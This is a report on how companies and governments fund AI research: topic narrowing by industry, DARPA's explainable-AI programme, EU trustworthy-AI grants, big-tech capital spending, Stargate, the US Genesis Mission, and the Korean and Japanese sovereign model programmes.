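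### Whether companies narrowed the choice of topics

If companies pay for most of the expensive work, they may also change what everybody else works on. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for signs of this in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They started from 1.84 million scientific papers that researchers had posted online by August 2020 and picked out those on AI. A statistical program grouped words that tend to occur together in the abstracts into topics. After removing vague topics, they had more than 550, such as online advertising, medical scans and automated proof.

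They measured diversity in several ways. The simplest measure is the sum of the squares of each topic's share of the papers, and a higher number means a more concentrated field. If 100 papers are spread evenly over ten topics, the sum is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. If one topic has 91 papers and the other nine have one each, it is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01², or about 0.83. Other measures also account for how different the topics are from each other, since ten topics within image recognition are less varied than ten spread over robotics, logic and law.

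On most of the measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (neural networks with many layers) spread to new problems, then levelled off from about 2017 or, in some versions, fell slightly. "Stagnation" therefore describes the result better than the title's "narrowing".

The difference between company research and other research is clearer. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning. They did relatively little on health, ethics, law or methods other than deep learning.

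The evidence weakens when one compares individual organisations and adjusts for how much each publishes. The three ran 18 versions of this calculation on 188 organisations. Companies were narrower in 15 of them, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, which work closely with companies.

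Company papers also received about twice as many citations as others, even after allowing for year, topic and the number of institutions involved. Other researchers may follow the companies' lead, or companies may hire people whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and does not establish causation, and they call for studies of what happens to researchers' topics when they move into industry.

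Another explanation gives company money a smaller part. Chips designed for video games turned out to be very good at the arithmetic neural networks need. Once deep learning worked, students and professors had good reason to take it up, whoever was paying. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the diversity in university research may reflect only inertia or a lack of equipment. But neural networks were themselves unfashionable for decades, so funders who support only what works now could miss the next such method.

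### DARPA's search for explanations

DARPA tried to move research in a direction that companies had neglected. Its explainable AI programme, XAI, addressed the difficulty of explaining a neural network's answers. A neural network produces an answer through millions of multiplications, and listing them would not help anyone understand the answer, whereas a logic program such as the one about Hana's grandchildren can list the facts and rules it used.

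David Gunning, who had earlier run the PAL programme, designed XAI. His August 2016 briefing for bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divided the work into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanation, and the psychology of what people find explanatory. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA wanted users to trust a system only as far as it deserved. An analyst should be able to tell why software had flagged a report, and a robot's operator should know when to step in.

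Eleven teams began developing explanation methods in May 2017, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies over four years.

One of the teams found a problem before it reached any users. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play Amidar, an old arcade game in which the player paints a board while avoiding enemies. The program played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. To explain a move, the researchers asked what the program would have done if, say, the enemy had not been there, but the resulting explanations made no sense. They then tried removing enemies, painting part of the board in advance and moving the player, and each time the score collapsed. The program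 had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general rule that could explain them.

DARPA and the Commission had worried about this weakness in the 2000s. The team also wanted to test MuZero, a newer method from DeepMind, on complex games. Although it was a contractor with Defense Department funding, it could not afford the computing needed to repeat the company's work.

Their main user study used a small version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Players first did the task alone, then with an AI helper that they could use or ignore, and then again after seeing explanations of how the helper chose its actions. With the explanations, players predicted more accurately when the helper would do well, and they scored better. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Many players started with badly wrong ideas about the AI, drawn from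 other games. An earlier attempt had failed because its AI was too complicated for anyone to explain to a beginner in an hour, so the later success may depend on choosing a manageable task.

Other results were less encouraging. Another XAI team compared four ways of presenting explanations and found no clear winner. Researchers later pooled experiments with 7,706 participants and found that people given AI advice with an explanation did only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. According to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), most methods produce an explanation after the system has produced its output, and making the system transparent this way is often difficult.

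The user studies were experiments, and in some tasks they showed that explanations change what people understand and do. No experiment tested whether DARPA's money changed the direction of AI research, though it clearly determined what a dozen teams worked on for four years. The managers said the programme had acted as a catalyst. It probably did, but researchers had published several well-known explanation methods before the first contract began.

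The managers also wrote in 2021 that the AI apocalypse, a popular worry when they planned the programme, now seemed a distant curiosity, a view that others shared.

### The EU's calls for "trustworthy AI"

The Commission used the same kind of influence on a larger scale. In April 2019, 52 experts it had appointed published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which should be lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and privacy. Companies could ignore them, but applicants for EU grants had to take them into account because officials began to write "trustworthy AI" into calls for proposals.

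A €50 million call in 2020 paid for networks of AI research centres. One network, TAILOR, aimed to combine learning with reasoning to make systems more trustworthy. Linköping University, which coordinated TAILOR, had worked on a robot with much the same combination in COSPAL fifteen years earlier. Horizon Europe, which succeeded Horizon 2020 in 2021, called for AI whose robustness and transparency others could verify.

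It is hard to know how much of this work was new. When the Commission turned from cognition to robotics, researchers had shown they could present existing plans in the funder's preferred terms. A rise in papers on trustworthy AI after 2019 would not show that the funding caused it, because companies, journals and American agencies were taking up the same subject at the time. A better test would compare teams whose proposals scored just above the funding line with teams just below it, since the two groups should be alike in most respects except the grant. If the winners moved further towards safety and transparency afterwards, the money probably caused the difference.

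Even a positive result would apply mainly to universities and to companies that wanted grants. Klinger and colleagues point out that most public research budgets are small compared with those of large technology companies. They doubt that targeted grants can redirect the field unless governments also change companies' incentives, for example by penalising harmful failures. The Commission had reached a similar view by April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, a law that would apply to companies whether or not they took Commission funding.

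## Company investment and federal programmes in the United States since 2023

### What the four largest spenders buy

By 2021 companies were building almost all of the largest AI models, and their spending has since grown far faster than any public budget. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that the capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta was over $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent of their total for 2024. That implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion, and their plans for 2026 come to nearly three times that.

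| $ billion | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent January–September | Spent July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 175.7 | 75.8 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 132 | about 51 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 106 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 83.1 | 34.9 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 496.7 | about 207 |

The plans are from Fitzgerald's tally. The nine-month figures come from a Turkish summary of the companies' accounts, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Most of the quarterly figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at over $515 billion, probably because the counts treat leased equipment differently. Meta (2026), for example, includes repayments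 on finance leases in its plan. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because other firms were late in delivering capacity.

These totals include spending on things other than AI. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports that Amazon's $220 billion is largely for AI data centres but also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. Amazon's accounts give a rough minimum for the AI share. In the year to September 2026, the company bought about $211 billion of property and equipment, $94.8 billion more than in the year before, and Amazon (2026) attributes the increase primarily to AI. If "primarily" means more than half of the increase, AI accounted for at least $47 billion, or 22 per cent of the total. The real share is almost certainly much higher, because Amazon was already building AI data centres a year earlier.

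Much of this equipment runs finished models for customers, so capital expenditure is a poor measure of research. Alphabet's loss on activities it runs for the whole group is a better indicator. According to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026), that loss was $7.66 billion in the third quarter, and the company attributed it mainly to AI research and development. At that rate, Alphabet would spend about $31 billion a year, although the category also includes other central costs.

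### How money becomes a trained model

AI developers can build data centres or rent them, and renting makes the price easier to see. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents a whole data centre in Memphis from SpaceX, the rocket company that also trains the Grok models. Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026), an enthusiastic account based on press reports, puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. That is roughly $5,700 per chip per month.

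Suppose a developer uses 100,000 of these chips for 90 days to train one model, and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the calculation is

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations,

at a rent of about $1.7 billion. During those three months the chips repeatedly predict the next piece of a text, measure the error and use backpropagation to adjust the model's weights. They have to exchange these adjustments all the time, which is why developers want so many chips in one place with very fast connections. At the end the developer has a set of weights, which it usually trains further on narrower tasks before release. The bill for the final run leaves out salaries, data and the many smaller experiments that came first.

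Whoever pays for the same chips can then use them to serve customers or train the next model. If Anthropic gave up its lease, SpaceX, which competes with it, could use the building for Grok or rent it to someone else. Google has also agreed to rent about 110,000 of SpaceX's chips for $920 million a month. When a developer stops training, the chips it used therefore remain available for other work, unless it owns them and leaves them idle.

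### The companies' growing need for outside money

For years these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits and have plenty left. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies brought in $144.3 billion more cash from operations than they invested. A year later, the difference was $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish summary. Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

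A profitable company can run short of cash in this way because it pays for a data centre during construction but deducts part of the cost from its profits only over later years. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* (2026) uses this to explain how Meta made an operating profit of $13 billion in the third quarter while investing $2.1 billion more than its operations brought in.

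The companies are borrowing to cover the gap between their investment and their available funds. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available.

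Investors might slow AI development without meaning to. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, by the Financial Times' count, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13 per cent. Alphabet's finance chief still said that capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027. The nearest precedent is the LISP machine industry, which collapsed because customers found something cheaper. Investors who withdrew now would also be acting for financial reasons, and they would probably come back if returns improved, whatever anyone thought about the danger of AI.

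### Stargate, announced and built

OpenAI owns little of the compute it uses. In January 2025 it announced Stargate at the White House with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX. They planned to invest up to $500 billion in data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) reported eighteen months later that the partners still had to prove they could turn the plan into infrastructure.

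The companies' actual spending is hard to add up because the costs are scattered across several firms' accounts. At the New Mexico site, a company linked to the investment firm Blue Owl develops the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. In Texas, Vantage Data Centers is building another campus for OpenAI. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks a third site, at Abilene, first among the data centres under construction in the state, but the $89.5 billion is the total value of all those data centres, including other companies' projects.

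Construction and permits are better evidence than the headline sum. Construction of the Vantage campus, known as Stargate Frontier, was well under way in October 2026. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that Texas then permitted 620 gas engines to power the campus, after a two-month pause in such approvals. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised to pause all data centre permits but acknowledged that she could not stop projects that already had them.

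The Stargate project in New Mexico is going less well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that by late 2028 the site will have computing power equivalent to 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly twenty times what Anthropic rents in Memphis. But the site needs its own power supply of up to 2.45 gigawatts, and residents and environmental groups objected to the original plan for gas turbines and diesel generators. According to *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt*, Oracle has sent the developers a force majeure notice, which may limit what it owes them if power or permits come late.

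OpenAI has kept signing data center deals, and in August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Even Meta's large Louisiana site had only about 1.6 gigawatts of computing equipment running that October, so most of OpenAI's 10 gigawatts must still be planned.

### How the Genesis Mission joins laboratories, data and models

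The largest federal effort, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up other sciences. President Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy, which runs most of the national laboratories, in charge. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) gives the mission's goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, who used to run IBM's research division, directs the mission.

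The laboratories contribute experimental facilities and expertise, companies contribute computing and models, and universities train researchers, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). The teams typically own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

One project, AXIS, is looking for better ways to extract rare-earth elements from American sources. Researchers use a language model for chemistry to generate molecules that might bind a particular rare-earth ion and release it when the voltage changes, then test them with laboratory experiments and neutron measurements. The model can generate far more molecules than anyone could make, so the method needs both the model and the instruments. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026) describes a second project, on nuclear fusion, that will train fast approximate models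 of the physics so that operators can plan the next pulse from the control room.

Much of the work is preparing data. Gil told FedScoop that putting a dataset on a website doesn't make it usable for AI (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Teams have prepared hundreds of datasets so far, and many scientific instruments still need upgrading.

The department received more than 5,000 proposals and began 297 projects, about one for every 17 proposals. By comparison, the European Commission funded one in seven proposals in its first FP7 call for cognitive systems. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 Genesis projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four.

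The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for the technology in these projects. One project is an automated assistant that helps tune equipment at a physics facility, so the department clearly does not mean AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would need to exclude this use of the word.

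### Which federal money is new

The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when it began. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the government would put $5 billion into AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies. FedScoop's later figure of more than $5 billion from around 15 agencies probably refers to the same pledge.

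| Sum | Where it comes from | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion for AI in science | Existing agencies | Pledged, so mostly reassigned |
| $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | Request to Congress for 2027 | Both chambers rejected it |
| Up to $467.8 million for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices | Senate committee draft for 2027 | Not yet law |
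| $159 million for 12 larger Genesis projects | Energy Department's Office of Science | Awarded in October |
| $2.5 billion from companies | Compute, access to models and similar help | Committed, in kind |

The Senate committee's ceiling is well under half of what the White House wanted for the office. Until Congress passed a budget, the department had to work at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

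The companies value the products they are providing at $2.5 billion, which is more than five years of funding at the Senate committee's level. Providing them also gives the companies some influence over a public programme, because a company that withdrew its models could disrupt projects that the department had already approved.

Kratsios said total federal research funding would fall in 2027. When committee members asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he was not aware of the details. According to Zhang, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, and there is no list of cancelled grants that would settle the matter. Still, if agencies put $5 billion into one purpose while their total funding shrinks, they must have less for everything else, perhaps including AI research that does not serve another science.

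The way the NSF chooses projects may change too. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, decide which proposals receive money. Kratsios defended the rule by saying too few grants now pursue groundbreaking ideas, while thousands of scientists objected. The rule would make civilian agencies a little more like DARPA, where one official can start or drop a line of research, but without DARPA's requirement that the official know the technology well.

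The NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource, which it started as a pilot in January 2024. Academics apply to use data, models, government computers and computing that companies donate. The pilot addresses the shortage that kept one of DARPA's contractors from repeating DeepMind's work, but it would not let a university train a frontier model. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered close to $30 million in prizes to teams whose software could find and repair security flaws automatically, and leading AI companies let the teams use their models.

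### One federal dollar for every 146

The midpoint of the four companies' combined plans for 2026 is $730 billion. The $5 billion federal pledge equals 0.7 per cent of that, or one dollar for every 146 from the companies.

The two sums cover different kinds of spending. The companies' figure covers buildings and equipment around the world, most of which they will use to serve customers, but not their researchers' salaries. The federal pledge covers grants, datasets and research facilities, perhaps over several years, and excludes most military research. The Senate committee's $467.8 million and Alphabet's research costs are slightly more comparable. On an annual basis, the ratio between them is about 1 to 65, and Alphabet is only one company.

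### What small sums can still steer

The government's national laboratories have neutron sources, particle accelerators and decades of records, which companies cannot easily buy. A developer that wants its model to design materials needs experiments to check the results. The Energy Department can draw companies towards fusion or rare earths fairly cheaply by choosing the problems to be worked on. Its 12 larger projects cost an average of about $13 million each. The Genesis consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July to around 70 in November, so its members evidently value access to the laboratories.

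Defence purchasing influences AI companies less than is often assumed. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department can require security features or reliability tests in return, and other buyers may then ask for the same. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $127.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so it could refuse a condition it disliked and lose only a small share of its sales.

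Testing models costs even less. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Government testers can use classified knowledge that companies mostly lack, for example about nuclear weapons. A good standard can also spread through contracts and insurance without a law. Testing and standards affect how companies build and release a model, but have little effect on whether they train the next one.

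### Spending on safety research

Nobody publishes a reliable total for what American agencies and companies spend on making AI systems safe. The clearest public figure is for an NSF programme on safe learning systems, which offered $20 million from 2023, part of it from the charity Open Philanthropy. That year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also joined several charities to set up a fund of just over $10 million for outside researchers.

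These figures are old, and they are minimums because most company safety research happens inside the companies, whose accounts don't separate it from other research. If Alphabet devoted 1 per cent of its $7.66 billion quarterly loss to safety, that would be $77 million, nearly four times the whole NSF programme. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligent systems, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

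## State-backed AI programmes in Japan, Korea and the European Union since 2023

South Korea, Japan and the European Union are all funding sovereign models, meaning AI models built under national or European control to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. They have far less money for this than the American companies. In May 2026 South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that his government's entire AI budget was about what one big American technology company invests, according to Money Today's *배경훈 "韓 '미토스' 만들 수 있어…AI 인프라 투자 가속해야* (2026). His comparison overstated South Korea's AI budget, which was ₩9.9 trillion ($6.7 billion) for 2026. In the third quarter of that year, Amazon spent about that much on capital expenditure every eight days.

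### Korea's contest for a national model

Korea's science ministry launched its Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. The ministry wanted Korean companies to train such models from scratch, without using anyone else's weights. The goal was to reach about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*.

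That August the ministry chose five consortia, listed in The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. Kakao and KT, two of the country's best-known technology companies, applied but were not chosen. Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined the project later.

| Lead company | Some of its partners | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, chip designer FuriosaAI | Still competing |
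| SK Telecom | Game developer Krafton, 42dot, chip designer Rebellions | Still competing |
| Upstage | Start-ups Nota, Lablup and Flitto | Still competing |
| Naver Cloud | Twelve Labs (a US start-up), universities | Out in January 2026 |
| NC AI | Lotte Innovate, universities | Out in January 2026 |
| Motif Technologies | – | Out in August 2026 |

The government promised the original five teams a total of ₩200 billion in data, processors and other support. It planned to buy about ₩10 billion of datasets for all of them to share, including material from the National Archives, the statistics office and the patent office, and to provide another ₩20 billion worth of broadcast video. It lent GPUs to LG, Upstage and NC AI. SK Telecom and Naver, which were also competing, had won a separate tender to supply GPUs to the project. In return for the government's support, the teams offered licences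 that would let other companies use their models commercially.

In the first round, in January 2026, NC AI was eliminated because of its scores. The ministry ruled out Naver because its model used a ready-made vision component from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, which the ministry decided broke the rule about independence. Motif then won a place in an extra selection.

Each team could use about 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors in the first half of 2026, and the ministry raised this to about 1,000 for the second half. 유 (2026), in *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’*, puts the cost of renting 1,000 for six months at about ₩40 billion a team. That is roughly $5,000 per processor per month, close to what Anthropic pays in Memphis, so Korea was getting a normal price. But Anthropic rents about 220 times as many processors at that site as each Korean team received.

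### The second round and the distance to the frontier

In August the ministry marked the four remaining teams out of 100. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, sets out how:

- Benchmarks counted for 40 points. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests and which developers around the world use to compare models, provided 25. A Korean public agency, the NIA, provided the other 15 by testing mathematics, knowledge, long documents, safety, reliability, Korean and obedience to instructions.
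- Ten outside experts from industry, universities and research institutes gave up to 35 points for the technology, the results so far and the likely benefit to others. They also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence.
- Users gave up to 25 points. Forty-nine heads of AI start-ups controlled 15 of these, and 185 members of the public, chosen to match the population by age and sex, controlled 10.

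The ministry at first published only the top mark in each category. 송 reports in *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* that the ministry released the rest after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed.

| Team | International index (25) | NIA tests (15) | Experts (35) | Start-up heads (15) | Public (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
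| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif had the best benchmark total but came last overall. It beat SK Telecom by 3.1 points on the international index but fell 7.9 points behind on the other measures, including 5.0 points in the scores from the two groups of users. According to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026), the ministry said Motif had outstanding technology but a somewhat less usable model. Upstage got credit for putting its model into the web portal Daum and for working with FuriosaAI's Korean-designed chips. Spending public money this way is defensible if the aim is to get Korean industry to use Korean AI, but it is an odd way to catch up with the frontier.

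It also makes the ministry's progress figures look better than they are. 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* that the gap on the international index shrank from 19 points in January (32 for the best Korean model, 51 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2) to 16 in August (47 against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5). But the 47 was Motif's score, and the ministry eliminated Motif that same day. The marks in the table seem to be about a quarter of each model's index score, which would put Upstage, the highest-scoring remaining team on this measure, at about 38. The gap for the teams that kept their public support would then be about 25 points, wider than in January. A score of 38 is also only 60 per cent of 63, although a percentage of an index like this is a rough guide at best.

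The remaining companies did better on narrower tests. SK Telecom's model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and Upstage's could process up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once, as many as the leading models.

Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’* reports that Motif said it would keep developing frontier models without government support. If it succeeds, it will be a small example of a project continuing after losing its funder, but a start-up that has just lost a public contest would probably make such a statement regardless.

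### From three rivals to one large investment

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model whose abilities in computer security alarmed several governments. Korean officials concluded that their contest was too small. The ministry consulted about ten experts from major AI companies in May and June, and they reportedly agreed that a different scale of investment was needed. In October Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung confirmed a separate "frontier AI" programme, for which the government had put ₩4.7 trillion in its draft 2027 budget.

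About ₩3.9 trillion of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and ₩800 billion would buy training data, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026). Another ₩25 billion would bring 20 researchers from abroad. The whole sum is about twenty times what the ministry would pay to rent 1,000 processors for each of the three teams for a year. In 2025 the government's purchase was 13,000 GPUs for ₩1.46 trillion, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026). At ₩390 million each, the Vera Rubin GPUs are about three and a half times as expensive.

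The government would buy shares in the venture instead of giving grants, and companies would have to put in matching money. The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* reports that the ministry hoped to pick a lead developer as early as February 2027 and start in March. The ministry had not decided whether to set up a new company or whether to admit foreign investors.

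Despite this funding, the ministry set itself a lower target than in 2025. Ryu said it was unrealistic to try to compete as an equal with the richest American companies. He thought Korea could come close to the best Chinese models, most of which anyone can download (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*). That seems more realistic than aiming for 95 per cent of the frontier, which had moved 12 index points in seven months.

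The change of plan drew complaints from several sides. The ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the two eventual winners of the contest. Bae told a parliamentary hearing on 23 October that a jump from 1,000 processors to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry opened the programme to new applicants (이 (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*). It is now uncertain how much winning the contest will be worth to the three remaining teams. Ryu told critics that the contest's guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend its support. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told The Korea Times that users may prefer the frontier model if it succeeds, which would weaken the case for the other one (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026). The ministry says the older project will supply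 models for particular industries and public services.

At the same hearing, Bae said that Korea also needs frontier AI so that it can respond to the superintelligence that the United States and China are discussing. Advocates of a halt see the same possibility as a reason not to build frontier AI. Bae also told members that resources alone would not produce a model like Mythos.

### What the Korean parliament approved

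The South Korean government requested ₩10.1 trillion for AI in 2026. Parliament redirected ₩4.3 trillion from AI programmes, policy funds and other items, according to The Korea Herald's *Assembly passes budget for 2026 before legal deadline*. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) puts the final AI budget at ₩9.9 trillion, nearly three times the previous year's, so most of the redirected money must have come from outside AI.

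The figures for 2027 are harder to follow because officials and newspapers use several totals that contain one another.

| ₩ trillion, 2027 | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 825 | The whole national budget | Passed |
| 21.3 | AI, chip factories, robots, data centres, and their power and water | Proposed in September |
| About 16.5 | AI spending by all ministries | Proposed |
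| 9.4 | The science ministry's AI spending, part of the 16.5 | Passed |
| 4.7 | The frontier programme, reportedly part of the 9.4 | Proposed |
| 4.6 | Processors, data and training of specialists, part of the 9.4 | Passed |
| Over 10 | AI investments and loans by the Public Growth Fund, a separate state and private fund | Planned |

The estimate of ₩16.5 trillion follows from the science ministry's statement that its ₩9.4 trillion was 57 per cent of all government spending on AI, as reported in Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*. The last row comes from The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That fund expects to recover much of its money, so its sums are not comparable with grants.

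Parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2026. The Korea Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026) reports the approved ₩9.4 trillion, including the ₩4.6 trillion. The September draft had planned nearly the same amount for the same three purposes, mostly for the frontier programme, so Parliament seems to have kept the programme largely intact. The ministry has not confirmed this line by line because, according to SBS's *내년 과기정통부 예산 29.7조…'AI 대전환' 확대*, it published only about two pages on its approved budget.

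The money for frontier AI comes from a new ₩162.3 trillion Future Fund, which the government is financing with extra tax revenue from the semiconductor boom. The main dispute was over control. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member, objected that a company with ₩16 trillion of capital, about ₩5 trillion of it public, could end up operating without parliamentary supervision (Segye Ilbo's *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화*). His party wanted to use the revenue to repay debt. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) describes a compromise under which the fund goes ahead, but the government may change its spending by only 20 per cent without asking parliament, down from the proposed 30. The government may also use the surplus to redeem government bonds.

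Part of the budget pays for using AI rather than developing it. On 15 December the government was due to launch "AI for all", a set of chatbots and assistants that run on domestic models and can deal with government offices on a person's behalf. SK Telecom, KT and Kakao built them, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). KT and Kakao joined the project within about a year of failing to get into the model contest.

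### Japan's many small grants and its large chip subsidies

Japan has spread its support for models much more widely. In February 2024 the economy ministry and NEDO, its agency for industrial research, started GENIAC, a scheme that subsidises computing for Japanese developers. A team applies with a plan for a model, receives subsidised cloud computing for about half a year, and shares some of what it learns with the other teams. The first round cost about ¥8.4 billion and supported ten teams, including the University of Tokyo, Sakana AI and Preferred Elements. The second had 20 projects and the third, from July 2025, had 24.

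GENIAC does not require recipients to train models from scratch. Preferred Elements trained its 100-billion-parameter model, PLaMo, that way. Two other recipients built on foreign models: ABEJA continued training a model from the French company Mistral, and Shisa.AI adapted Meta's Llama. Korea's rules would probably have excluded both. Adapting an existing model lets a small company produce a good Japanese-language model much more cheaply, but the company then depends on a foreign one to keep publishing weights.

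In late 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a larger government plan to provide about ¥1 trillion over five years for a new company that would develop a domestic model with around a trillion parameters. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were reported to be among those involved, and the main customers would be manufacturers and robot makers. The draft budget for fiscal 2026, which began in April 2026, allocated ¥387.3 billion to the economy ministry for domestic foundation models, data and AI for robots. As in Korea, the government had first funded many modest models and then decided to concentrate its money.

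Japan has committed far more money to chips than to AI models. By 2025 the government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that aims to make the most advanced processors in Hokkaido from 2027, and it planned to bring the total to about ¥2.9 trillion by fiscal 2027. The draft budget for fiscal 2026 included ¥150 billion to buy more shares in Rapidus. The government also promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for two factories of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in Kumamoto. These sums are part of a framework of more than ¥10 trillion for chips and AI up to fiscal 2030. In April 2024 the government awarded ¥72.5 billion in subsidies to five companies that run AI data centres. Sakura Internet got up to ¥50.1 billion of this and spent it largely on Nvidia processors.

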